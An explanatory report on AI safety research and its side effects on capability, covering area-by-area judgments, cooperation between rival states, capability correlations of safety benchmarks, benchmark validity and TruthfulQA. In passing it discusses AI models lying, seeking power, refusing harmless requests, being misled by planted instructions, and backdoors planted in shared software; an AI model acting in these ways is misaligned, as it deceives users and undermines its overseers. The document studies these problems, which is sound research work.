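The fifth question treats humans as the only available example of general intelligence. If smarter people are reliably better at something, more capable machines may also become better at it without special effort. This is a reasonable first guess, but machines may not have the same pattern of strengths as people, so an experiment on models would be better evidence.

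Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled in sheets for several published papers. One paper introduced 25 text adventure games, with immoral actions labeled, to test whether agents behave well. Under the second question, they admitted that the team had modified a popular software library to make a language model run faster, which helps capabilities research. For adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, they noted that other researchers had used the technique to improve language models. For a method of training anomaly detectors, they noted that the field might lead to better ways of choosing training data.

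In all three cases, the researchers left the box for general capability goals unticked because they judged the effects too small, too speculative or not part of the work. Those judgments may well be right. But Hendrycks and Mazeika co-authored two of the three papers, and the sheet sets no threshold for how large an effect must be before it counts. Researchers who fill in their own sheets also have an obvious reason to judge their work's side effects minor.

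### The 2022 judgments, area by area

For each research area, Hendrycks and Woodside considered whether greater general capability improves the safety property by default, and whether research on the property increases general capability. The table summarises their answers for ten areas.

| Area | Effect of greater capability on the safety problem | Effect of the research on capability |
|---|---|---|
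| Power-averseness (not seeking more power than a task needs) | Probably makes it worse, because seeking power becomes a more workable strategy | Lowers capability somewhat by default |
| Honesty | Little evidence of improvement; lying may become more effective | Easy to avoid if researchers leave accuracy aside; lie detectors might reveal hidden knowledge that others could exploit |
| Moral decision-making | Helps, through better understanding of the world and of consequences | Avoidable if researchers do not model task preferences or build better general world models |
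| Adversarial robustness | Barely helps | Almost never raises capability for images, and often lowers it; examples written by people seem to raise it for text |
| Anomaly detection | Helps somewhat, though some common training methods do harm | Especially easy to avoid |
| Calibration | Often helps, though some common training methods do harm | None by default |
| Trojans (hidden backdoors) | No known effect | Unlikely |
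| Transparency | Makes it worse, as models have become more opaque over time | None so far; broader studies of how models improve with scale might have some |
| Cyber defence | Helps, through better reasoning and analysis of longer programs | Small, because most of the work is engineering |
| Forecasting for political leaders | Only weakly related; better information retrieval could help | Small so far, but work should stop if it begins to feed general abilities |

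The answers in the two columns can differ because they concern opposite directions of cause and effect. For example, a better general model may be much better at defending computers, even if building a malware detector from it contributes nothing to the next general model.

Hendrycks and Woodside expect research on anomaly detection and calibration to have few capabilities externalities because much of it leaves the underlying model fixed. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time, for example, a researcher can add a step that lowers its stated confidence to 70% without changing its answers. This makes its stated confidence a more useful warning of errors without improving its performance on the task.

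Most other entries have weaker support. They are judgments rather than measurements, made by Hendrycks and Woodside, who advocate the rule and did not run a common test across the ten areas. Some were based on experimental results, such as the finding that adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Others were based on comparisons with people. For forecasting, they pointed out that exceptional skill seems hard to acquire even for clever people, which may tell us little about machines.

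The table also includes only problems where Hendrycks and Woodside thought researchers could avoid externalities, so it is not surprising that they found few large ones. The table is evidence that such problems exist, but it cannot show what share of all safety research they make up.

Several of the favourable entries apply only to a narrow form of the work, and a modest change of aim could turn a project with few externalities into one with many. Cyber defence, for instance, includes programs that detect malicious software but excludes ones that automatically search for ways to break in. The same is true of two areas outside the table. Training AI agents to cooperate could make them better at games and planning in general, so Hendrycks and Woodside would prefer to give them a disposition to cooperate. Automating moral philosophy could turn into automating research of every kind, so they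 would apply existing models to philosophy rather than build better AI researchers.

Forecasting is the hardest safety research area to defend under this rule. The x-risk sheet lists general prediction among the capability goals, and Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge the objection that prediction is the essence of intelligence. They answer that most forecasting work is engineering that does not affect the underlying models. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the area tentative and say it would be less worthwhile if capabilities externalities proved hard to avoid.

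Events since 2022 have supported at least one entry, the judgment that greater capability would help cyber defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, though the same discoveries can also help attackers.

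### Safety research between rival states

Governments have their own reason to care about capabilities externalities, since a country may want to work with a rival on AI safety without helping it build more powerful systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of research with this problem in mind. Its example of a safety technique with externalities is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its replies.

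Bucknall and colleagues divide the concern about capability into two risks. Joint research between two countries might advance the most capable AI systems in the world, or it might help a rival catch up. The first can happen without the second, since a discovery that helps both countries equally advances the frontier without changing who leads. They add two risks that have little to do with capability. Joint research might expose secrets, or it might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

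| Area of cooperation | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

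Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computation a company used in a training run. Proving that the company reported the right figure probably doesn't improve the model. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly consist of what all parties already know. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider these two areas easier for rivals to share.

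Infrastructure is riskier because software or computing facilities that help people run safety experiments can also help them build more capable models. However, so much of this infrastructure already exists that a little more may not matter.

Evaluations can also advance capabilities, though this risk is less obvious. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers try to draw out its best performance, and their techniques may be useful to developers too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which is valuable in evaluations but also significantly improved models' results on many tasks.

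These ratings, like those of 2022, are judgments. They come closest to a softer form of version 3 of the rule, one that treats externalities as a matter of degree. Bucknall and colleagues chose not to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so we cannot tell from their ratings whether a project's safety gain would outweigh its effect on capability. They explicitly say that rivals need not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

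This kind of cooperation has a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of the coded locks on its nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Both countries benefited from preventing unauthorised detonations, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A safeguard this separate from the hazard passes all three versions of the rule.

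The 2026 Singapore statement discusses the idea as "areas of mutual interest". Bengio and colleagues argue that some safety advances give a developer little competitive edge, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. They cite Bucknall and colleagues and list certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as candidates. Including evaluations is more optimistic than the 2025 ratings, though the word "certain" leaves room to exclude sensitive ones.

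Bengio and colleagues limit their statement to research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". This is looser than version 3, because research that makes AI both more trustworthy and more powerful could still qualify. They also argue that more reliable and secure AI agents would benefit business as well as safety, since doubts about reliability are holding back adoption. Bucknall and colleagues see the same effect as a possible risk, because safety advances that make a system more suitable for deployment may also advance the capabilities that rivals are competing over.

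## How correlation between safety benchmarks and capability is measured

To tell whether a method beats the default trend, researchers need to know how safety scores usually change with capability. Ren and colleagues measured this relationship for dozens of safety benchmarks. They tested many language models on ordinary tasks and combined each model's results into a single capabilities score. They then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

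They analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models as separate groups. Most of their published results are for the chat models, which ranged from 0.5 billion parameters (a version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5) to 180 billion (a version of Falcon). They left commercial models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis, partly because the probabilities these models assign to each answer were hard to obtain. The 12 capability benchmarks included school maths problems, medical exam questions, logic puzzles and tests of common sense.

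### From twelve benchmarks to one score

Ren and colleagues standardise the scores on each of the 12 benchmarks by subtracting the mean across the models and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every benchmark has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A plain average of the raw results would give too much influence to benchmarks with widely spread scores. If models score between 85% and 90% on one test and between 5% and 60% on another, differences in their averages come almost entirely from the second test.

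They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capabilities score is its position along that direction.

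In symbols, let *B*ᵢⱼ be the standardised score of model *i* on benchmark *j*. A set of weights *v*ⱼ, whose squares add up to 1, gives model *i* the score

*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ.

The first principal component is the set of weights that makes the variance of these scores as large as possible. Here is a made-up example with three models and two benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Knowledge, standardised | Maths, standardised | Capabilities score |
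|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 10% | −1.22 | −0.93 | −1.52 |
| Y | 60% | 20% | 0 | −0.46 | −0.33 |
| Z | 80% | 60% | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.85 |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are always 1/√2, or about 0.71, so model X scores 0.71 × (−1.22) + 0.71 × (−0.93) = −1.52. With more than two, the weights usually differ, and benchmarks that correlate strongly with the rest get larger weights. Zero is the average score for the group, so scores are meaningful only within one set of models. In the real data, chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

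The first principal component captured 78.3% of the variance in scores on the 12 capability benchmarks for base models and 70.8% for chat models. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would capture about 8%. If every pair of *b* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, it would capture (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b*. The average correlation for chat models was 0.675, which gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%. This is close to the reported 70.8%, so that figure shows little more than that models good at one of these tasks tend to be good at the others, and it does not prove that a single underlying ability produces the scores.

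### From the capabilities score to a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues next orient each safety metric so that a higher score means a safer model. They then compute the metric's Spearman correlation with the capabilities score across the models and call the result the capabilities correlation. For image models, they use ImageNet accuracy instead of a capabilities score.

They also report a separate compute correlation, between the safety metric and estimated training compute, for the 21 chat models with enough public information. This is a useful check on the choice of capability benchmarks but not independent confirmation, because the capabilities score and training compute had a rank correlation of 0.965 among base models. A safety metric that correlates with one will nearly always correlate with the other.

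Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they give the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 0.675, and the correlation between maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, 0.815. These comparisons show why 0.7 or 0.8 is high, but they do not explain why the cutoff for a low correlation should be 0.40 rather than some other value.

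Their main finding is that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capabilities and compute. The 26 main correlations they report for chat and image models divide as follows.

| Correlation between safety and capability | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Above 0.40 | 12 |
| From −0.40 to 0.40 | 7 |
| Below −0.40 | 7 |

The exact cut-off hardly affects the finding of "around half". Eleven of the 12 high results are above 0.60, and no result lies between 0.34 and 0.45, so any cut-off from 0.34 to 0.62 would leave 11 or 12 results above it. The choice of benchmarks matters more. Three of the 26 results come from parts of a single test of dangerous knowledge, and Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. "Around half" therefore applies to the tests they examined and may not hold for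 safety research in general.

Ren and colleagues call every correlation below 0.40 "low", including strongly negative ones, but a correlation of −0.87 ties a safety metric to capability as tightly as one of 0.87. When the correlation is near zero, more capable models are neither safer nor less safe on that metric, but when it is strongly negative, they tend to be less safe. A developer cannot raise its score by building a bigger model in either case, so neither kind of benchmark is easy to use for safetywashing. But if the pattern continues, the problem measured by a negatively correlated benchmark will get worse with each generation of models unless someone works on it.

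### What Ren and colleagues recommend

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks be published with their capabilities correlation, and that designers look for safety properties that do not simply follow capability. They also want developers to claim better safety only when they make differential progress, and to recheck old benchmarks as training methods change. They suspect that companies under public pressure and researchers applying for safety grants have reasons to present capability work as safety work.

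Ren and colleagues think it would not be enough to keep the highly correlated benchmarks and ask researchers to use them only for comparing methods on the same model. They argue that if a popular benchmark rewards capability, people will eventually use it that way. For example, early work on recognising blurred or otherwise corrupted images used measures that controlled for a model's ordinary accuracy, but later researchers drifted towards measures that did not.

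In the version of the paper published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Ren and colleagues add a recommendation to use benchmarks with low capabilities correlations but develop safety methods that increase those correlations. They reason that a low correlation identifies a problem that bigger models will not solve, and that a good method changes this, so that later gains in capability also improve safety. They credit training on human feedback with doing this for toxic language. Once the correlation is strong enough, researchers can move on to other problems.

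This is a reasonable goal, but the correlation alone is a poor way to judge a method. A method that raised every model's safety score by 20 points would not change the models' order or the correlation, even though all of them would be safer. A method that helped only the most capable models could raise the correlation while doing less good overall.

### How far to trust a correlation from 26 models

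Correlations from small samples are imprecise. The usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation *r* from *n* independent models comes from converting *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converting both ends back. For *r* = 0.40 and *n* = 26, *z* is 0.424 and the margin is 0.409, so the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.68. A benchmark right on the cut-off might have almost no relationship with capability, or one as close as that between two typical capability benchmarks. The true interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider still.

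Even this assumes that the 26 chat models are independent, which they are not. They come from nine series, and eight of the models are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Models in a series usually share much of their training data and safety training, so one decision by Alibaba's engineers could affect all eight data points. The sample is probably equivalent to somewhere between nine and 26 independent models.

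| Measured correlation | If 9 independent models | If 26 | If 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.54 to 0.76 | −0.20 to 0.55 | −0.07 to 0.45 |
| 0.40 | −0.36 to 0.84 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| 0.60 | −0.11 to 0.90 | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.88 |

High correlations are therefore more trustworthy than low ones. A measured correlation of 0.80 is good evidence of a positive relationship even under the most pessimistic assumption, but a measured 0.20 could reflect a fairly strong positive or negative relationship.

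Ren and colleagues warn that the correlations depend on which models and benchmarks one chooses, and comparing the two versions of their study allows a rough check of this. The conference version uses 24 base models, 22 chat models and 14 capability benchmarks. The strongest correlations usually differ by only a few hundredths between the versions. Weaker ones are less stable. For chat models, one social bias test has a correlation of 0.29 in the conference version and −0.37 in the other. The correlations for some measures of power-seeking in text games also have opposite signs in the two versions, but they are nearly the same size, which looks more like a reversed scale than a real change.

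Comparing models of widely different sizes also produces higher correlations than comparing similar models would. The largest chat model in the study has 360 times as many parameters as the smallest, and very small models fail at almost everything. Capabilities scores vary much less among the seven highest-scoring chat models, with a standard deviation about 29% of the whole group's. If a safety metric had an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with capability across all 26 models, with the same linear relationship and the same scatter throughout, the correlation among the top seven would be about 0.36, which counts as low. A benchmark could therefore mostly measure capability across the whole range and still reflect other differences among the leading models, which developers most want to compare.

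Random error, by contrast, weakens the measured correlation. If chance accounted for three quarters of the variance in a safety metric, a true correlation of 0.80 would show up as 0.40. A benchmark with too few questions could therefore seem independent of capability just because its scores are noisy, and one scored at random would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, and that it may result from too little data to detect small changes.

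A rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are, so it does not show the slope, which is the number of points of safety associated with each point of capability. A metric that rises only from 90.0% to 90.5% across the models can still have a correlation of 1. Ren and colleagues point out that a metric is most useful for safetywashing when both its correlation and its slope are high. Researchers also need the slope to apply the second version of the rule, which compares a method's safety gain with the gain that the trend predicts.

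The slope relating scores on two benchmarks can vary between developers even when the overall correlation is strong. Amin (2026) compared 34 recent models from ten companies on two capability benchmarks, covering software repair and graduate-level science questions. The overall correlation was 0.72, but the slope was 1.15 for Google's models and 0.23 for DeepSeek's. If slopes between safety and capability benchmarks vary similarly, a single trend line for all developers could make one company's ordinary progress look like differential progress and hide another company's differential progress.

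### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Ren and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks differ from capability benchmarks, but a benchmark could pass that check and still not measure safety. To decide what a test measures, social scientists also look for convergent validity, which means that tests of the same thing give similar results, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different things agree less. For example, two depression questionnaires should rank patients in much the same order, and neither should rank them the way a vocabulary test does.

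Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They tested 53 models from 31 families and grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal of harmful requests. Because models within a family are related, they calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random instead of single models.

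They kept 48 benchmarks after dropping four on which the best model barely beat the median one and another four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. One of the latter four called for one-word replies, although 52 of its questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

Scores on benchmarks with the same label usually agreed for capability but often did not for safety, where the average correlation within a concept was 0.29 lower. Some pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe text had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties. Either way, a good result on one bias benchmark gives little reason to expect a good result on another.

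Capability benchmarks, by contrast, correlated about as strongly across different abilities as within the same ability, except for summarisation. This supports using a single capabilities score.

Desai and colleagues also partly confirmed the link between safety benchmarks and capability. In absolute value, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. But the average difference was only 0.04, which makes this much weaker evidence of a general pattern than the high correlations Ren and colleagues found for particular tests.

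For the 37 benchmarks with simple right or wrong answers, Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In the simplest version, the probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(θₘ − *b*ᵢ))),

where θₘ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty. The probability is 50% when the two are equal and about 73% when ability is one unit higher.

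For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with one ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then used each fit to predict the 20% of answers they had held back. If the two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should barely improve the predictions. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. For pairs with the same label, using separate abilities raised this chance by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks.

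The gain was largest, at 0.062, when they paired a benchmark for refusing harmful requests with one for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Higher scores are better on both kinds of benchmark, and their average correlation was −0.42, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. An overall safety score that averaged the two would hide this trade-off.

### The effect of scoring format

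Desai and colleagues also found signs that benchmarks agree because they use the same format. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, short answers compared with a key, and longer answers graded by another language model. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

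This comparison is less conclusive than it appears, because format and concept nearly coincide in these benchmarks. Every benchmark graded by a language model is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. This leaves little data for separating the effect of format from that of concept. Format may appear to matter more mainly because reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, which share formats, also agree with each other for the reasons already given.

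Two other results are harder to dismiss. The only multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also split bias benchmarks by race and gender, and found that race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than race scores, or gender scores, from different benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.72.

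Question format could also explain part of the correlations Ren and colleagues found. Most of their 12 capability benchmarks are multiple choice, and so are several of the safety benchmarks that correlate highly with capabilities. Their three tests of whether specially written prompts can get a model to help with something harmful use free responses, and these had negative correlations. But format cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the highly correlated benchmarks uses open-ended conversation, and a multiple-choice test of whether models flatter users had a strongly negative correlation.

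Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The effect of format was larger among the newer models. They did not remove the influence of general capability before comparing safety benchmarks, but they suggest doing this in future by subtracting the part of each score that the first principal component predicts. This would show whether two bias benchmarks still agree after controlling for capability.

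### Choosing a measure of capability

A capabilities correlation also depends on what researchers count as capability. Ren and colleagues counted a benchmark of graduate-level science questions as a capability test in the conference version of their study. In the other version, they counted it as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

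Capability benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and one of the 12 benchmarks in the study, the best score was 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is nearly impossible to score much above 93% honestly, and companies have stopped reporting results. When leading models all score close to the maximum, small chance differences determine their order. Their safety scores might then seem unrelated to capability only because the capability test no longer separates the models.

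The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks through item response theory. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, so it can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. Researchers can therefore add harder tests over time without rerunning every old model. A principal component, in its basic form, needs a result for every model on every benchmark. It can still be useful for other purposes. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested it as a step in predicting how well models would perform as agents.

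Training compute is simpler to use, but the capability a given amount produces changes over time. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Two models trained with equal compute several years apart may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use another measure, perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if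 it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Measuring perplexity requires no questions or answer key, so it avoids the effects of multiple-choice formats.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. Loss depends only on pretraining and leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan also pointed out that loss figures can't be compared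 between companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code.

Kaplan was writing about limits on AI development, but both objections also apply to studies of safety benchmarks. The second is easier to fix, since researchers can measure every open model on the same text. Ivanov did this for open reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and got similar results with code, web pages and mixed text. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose over time, at 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open models overall. Perplexity would have missed about half of the recent progress in these models. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of leading commercial models.

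If reinforcement learning made models better at reasoning, and this raised their safety scores, a researcher who measured capability by perplexity would find little correlation between safety and capability. The researcher might then mistake the gain for differential progress. The correlation with compute in *Safetywashing* has a similar weakness, because the usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token, covers only pretraining. This mattered less for the chat models of early 2024 than it would for current reasoning models.

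## Truthfulness and oversight benchmarks

In 2021, TruthfulQA was a leading example of a benchmark on which larger models did worse, but scores on it now rise with capability. The questions have hardly changed, but the models and the usual way of scoring them have, so a better score no longer has the meaning it once seemed to have.

### Misconceptions that larger models repeated

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions about popular misconceptions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it replied that you may develop arthritis, but the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens.

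Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the model's training text. Larger models should produce more of these, since they are better at predicting what people write. They should make fewer mistakes in multiplication, because those come from not having learned enough.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful answer to every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The largest GPT-3 model did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, and was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person. With the standard prompt, larger GPT-3 models were less truthful. The last two columns of the table can be derived from the other three.

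| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative | True but uninformative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 12.6% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.4% |

The whole decline in truthfulness comes from the loss of true but uninformative answers. Informative answers were true about one time in five at every model size. Larger models made more false claims mainly because they made more claims of any kind, though the increase is still bad for users.

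This also helps in interpreting the Llama 2 base models' rising scores in 2023, which counted only answers that were both true and informative. GPT-3 had shown almost no trend on that measure, so the trend changed from flat to rising between 2021 and 2023, not from falling to rising.

Good evidence still supports the imitation explanation. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. On a multiple-choice version of the original questions, where models can't gain by being vague, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J series did 12% worse than the smallest. Lin and colleagues had discarded many candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, but they did not use the GPT-Neo/J series to choose questions.

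### Inverse scaling and its reversals

Inverse scaling means that a model does worse on a task as it gets better at predicting text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more cases, which awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. In one winning task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually manage this, while larger ones more often correct the mistake, apparently because they are more strongly biased toward normal text.

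Many of these trends did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Adding a single solved example to the prompt flattened or reversed the trend on the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling.

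Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor task". Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do the real task. On TruthfulQA, the distractor might be repeating what people often write. The largest PaLM model often scored no better than the smallest, so a reversal does not mean models have solved the task. Trends can also reverse for the worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on one task, which tested whether models ignore instructions planted in the input, first improved with scale and then declined.

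The trend on TruthfulQA had begun to reverse even earlier. In an update to their paper, Lin and colleagues reported that scores on the multiple-choice version rose again among the largest models in three newer series. The rise was slow. Extending the InstructGPT results in a straight line gave a score of only 48% for a model with 10²⁰ parameters, though they expected faster progress in practice. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found a capabilities correlation of 81.2% for chat models and 69.7% for base models. They concluded that TruthfulQA scores for chat models measured little more than accuracy.

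### What could have changed the trend

Developers now train chat models to give helpful and honest answers, which could stop them from repeating myths. This clearly mattered for one series of Anthropic models, which were trained to behave as though a prompt asking for honest answers were always present. Among the largest of these models, performance improved with size. Lin and colleagues note that without this training, the same series showed the earlier inverse trend, with larger models doing worse.

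But instruction training is not necessary for a positive trend. DeepMind's Gopher series and the Llama 2 base models also improved at large sizes without it. Instruction training also does not always help. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on human preferences consistently lowered multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, mostly during the stage in which models imitate example replies. *GRATH* (2024) compared several methods on one small Llama 2 chat model. Imitating example replies tended to lower the model's scores, but learning directly from pairs of better and worse replies raised its TruthfulQA accuracy by 6.65%.

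**Multiple-choice scoring.** In the most common multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, one correct answer appears among several wrong ones, some of which are paraphrases of each other. A model shown all the options can rule out the paraphrases, since only one answer is correct. In response, the benchmark's creators introduced a version with two options per question in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). Models ranked much the same on both versions, and nearly all did better with two options, so they probably had not been relying on this method.

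The new version has a different weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a simple classifier that ignores the question and uses only six features of the answer, such as its length and number of negations. It separated true from false answers 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. According to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*, the main reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports similar shortcuts in other popular multiple-choice tests, and finds that some models' rankings change considerably when they must write their own answers.

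These flaws make individual scores hard to trust, but they probably don't explain the link with capability. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs of answers, the new ranking of 14 open models had a correlation of 0.915 with the original. The Llama 2 base models also improved with size when they wrote their answers freely.

**Contamination.** TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. In *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), Haimes, Wenner and colleagues tested this by writing new questions to match one category of the benchmark. Three models that predate TruthfulQA scored about the same on the old and new questions, and people could not pick out the new ones more often than chance. But some of the 20 newer models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions.

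An effect this large could explain much of the 17-point gain among the Llama 2 base models, if the larger ones memorised more. But the inflation did not simply rise with capability, since it was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for the stronger GPT-4. Gopher appeared three months after TruthfulQA, probably too soon for many of the questions to be in its training data. So although contamination inflates scores, it cannot be the only reason for the reversal.

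The remaining explanation is that models became large enough to learn both myths and their corrections. This fits the improvement among base models and the reversals on other tasks. Gopher is imperfect evidence for it, because DeepMind also filtered the model's training text more heavily for quality, and better text contains fewer myths.

The benchmark's creators accept much of this explanation. In their 2025 reply, they say that a TruthfulQA score depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", and they count only the orientation as safety. If every company trained for a strong truthful orientation, most remaining differences between models would come from knowledge. They add that base models score well below chat models of similar capability, which suggests that later training improves the orientation. Such training need not add knowledge. According to the *GPT-4 Technical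 Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before training on human feedback and 74.0% after it.

Their argument is sound, and it supports using TruthfulQA more narrowly. The benchmark can still help a developer see whether a training method makes a given model repeat fewer myths, but it is a poor way to compare the safety of models that differ in knowledge.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

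Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, where honesty means that a model says what it believes. Researchers usually use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives consistently when it has no reason to give another. Such a belief need not be anything like a human one.

A small calculation shows why a truthfulness score cannot separate accuracy from honesty. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a model's belief is right with probability *a*, and its statement matches its belief with probability *h*, independently. The chance that its statement is true is then

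*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*),

where the second term covers a model that is mistaken and also says the opposite of what it believes. If *h* is 0.9 and *a* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the model goes from 58% true statements to 82%. If *a* is 0.9 and *h* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the result is exactly the same. The first model learned more facts and the second stopped lying, but their truthfulness scores are identical.

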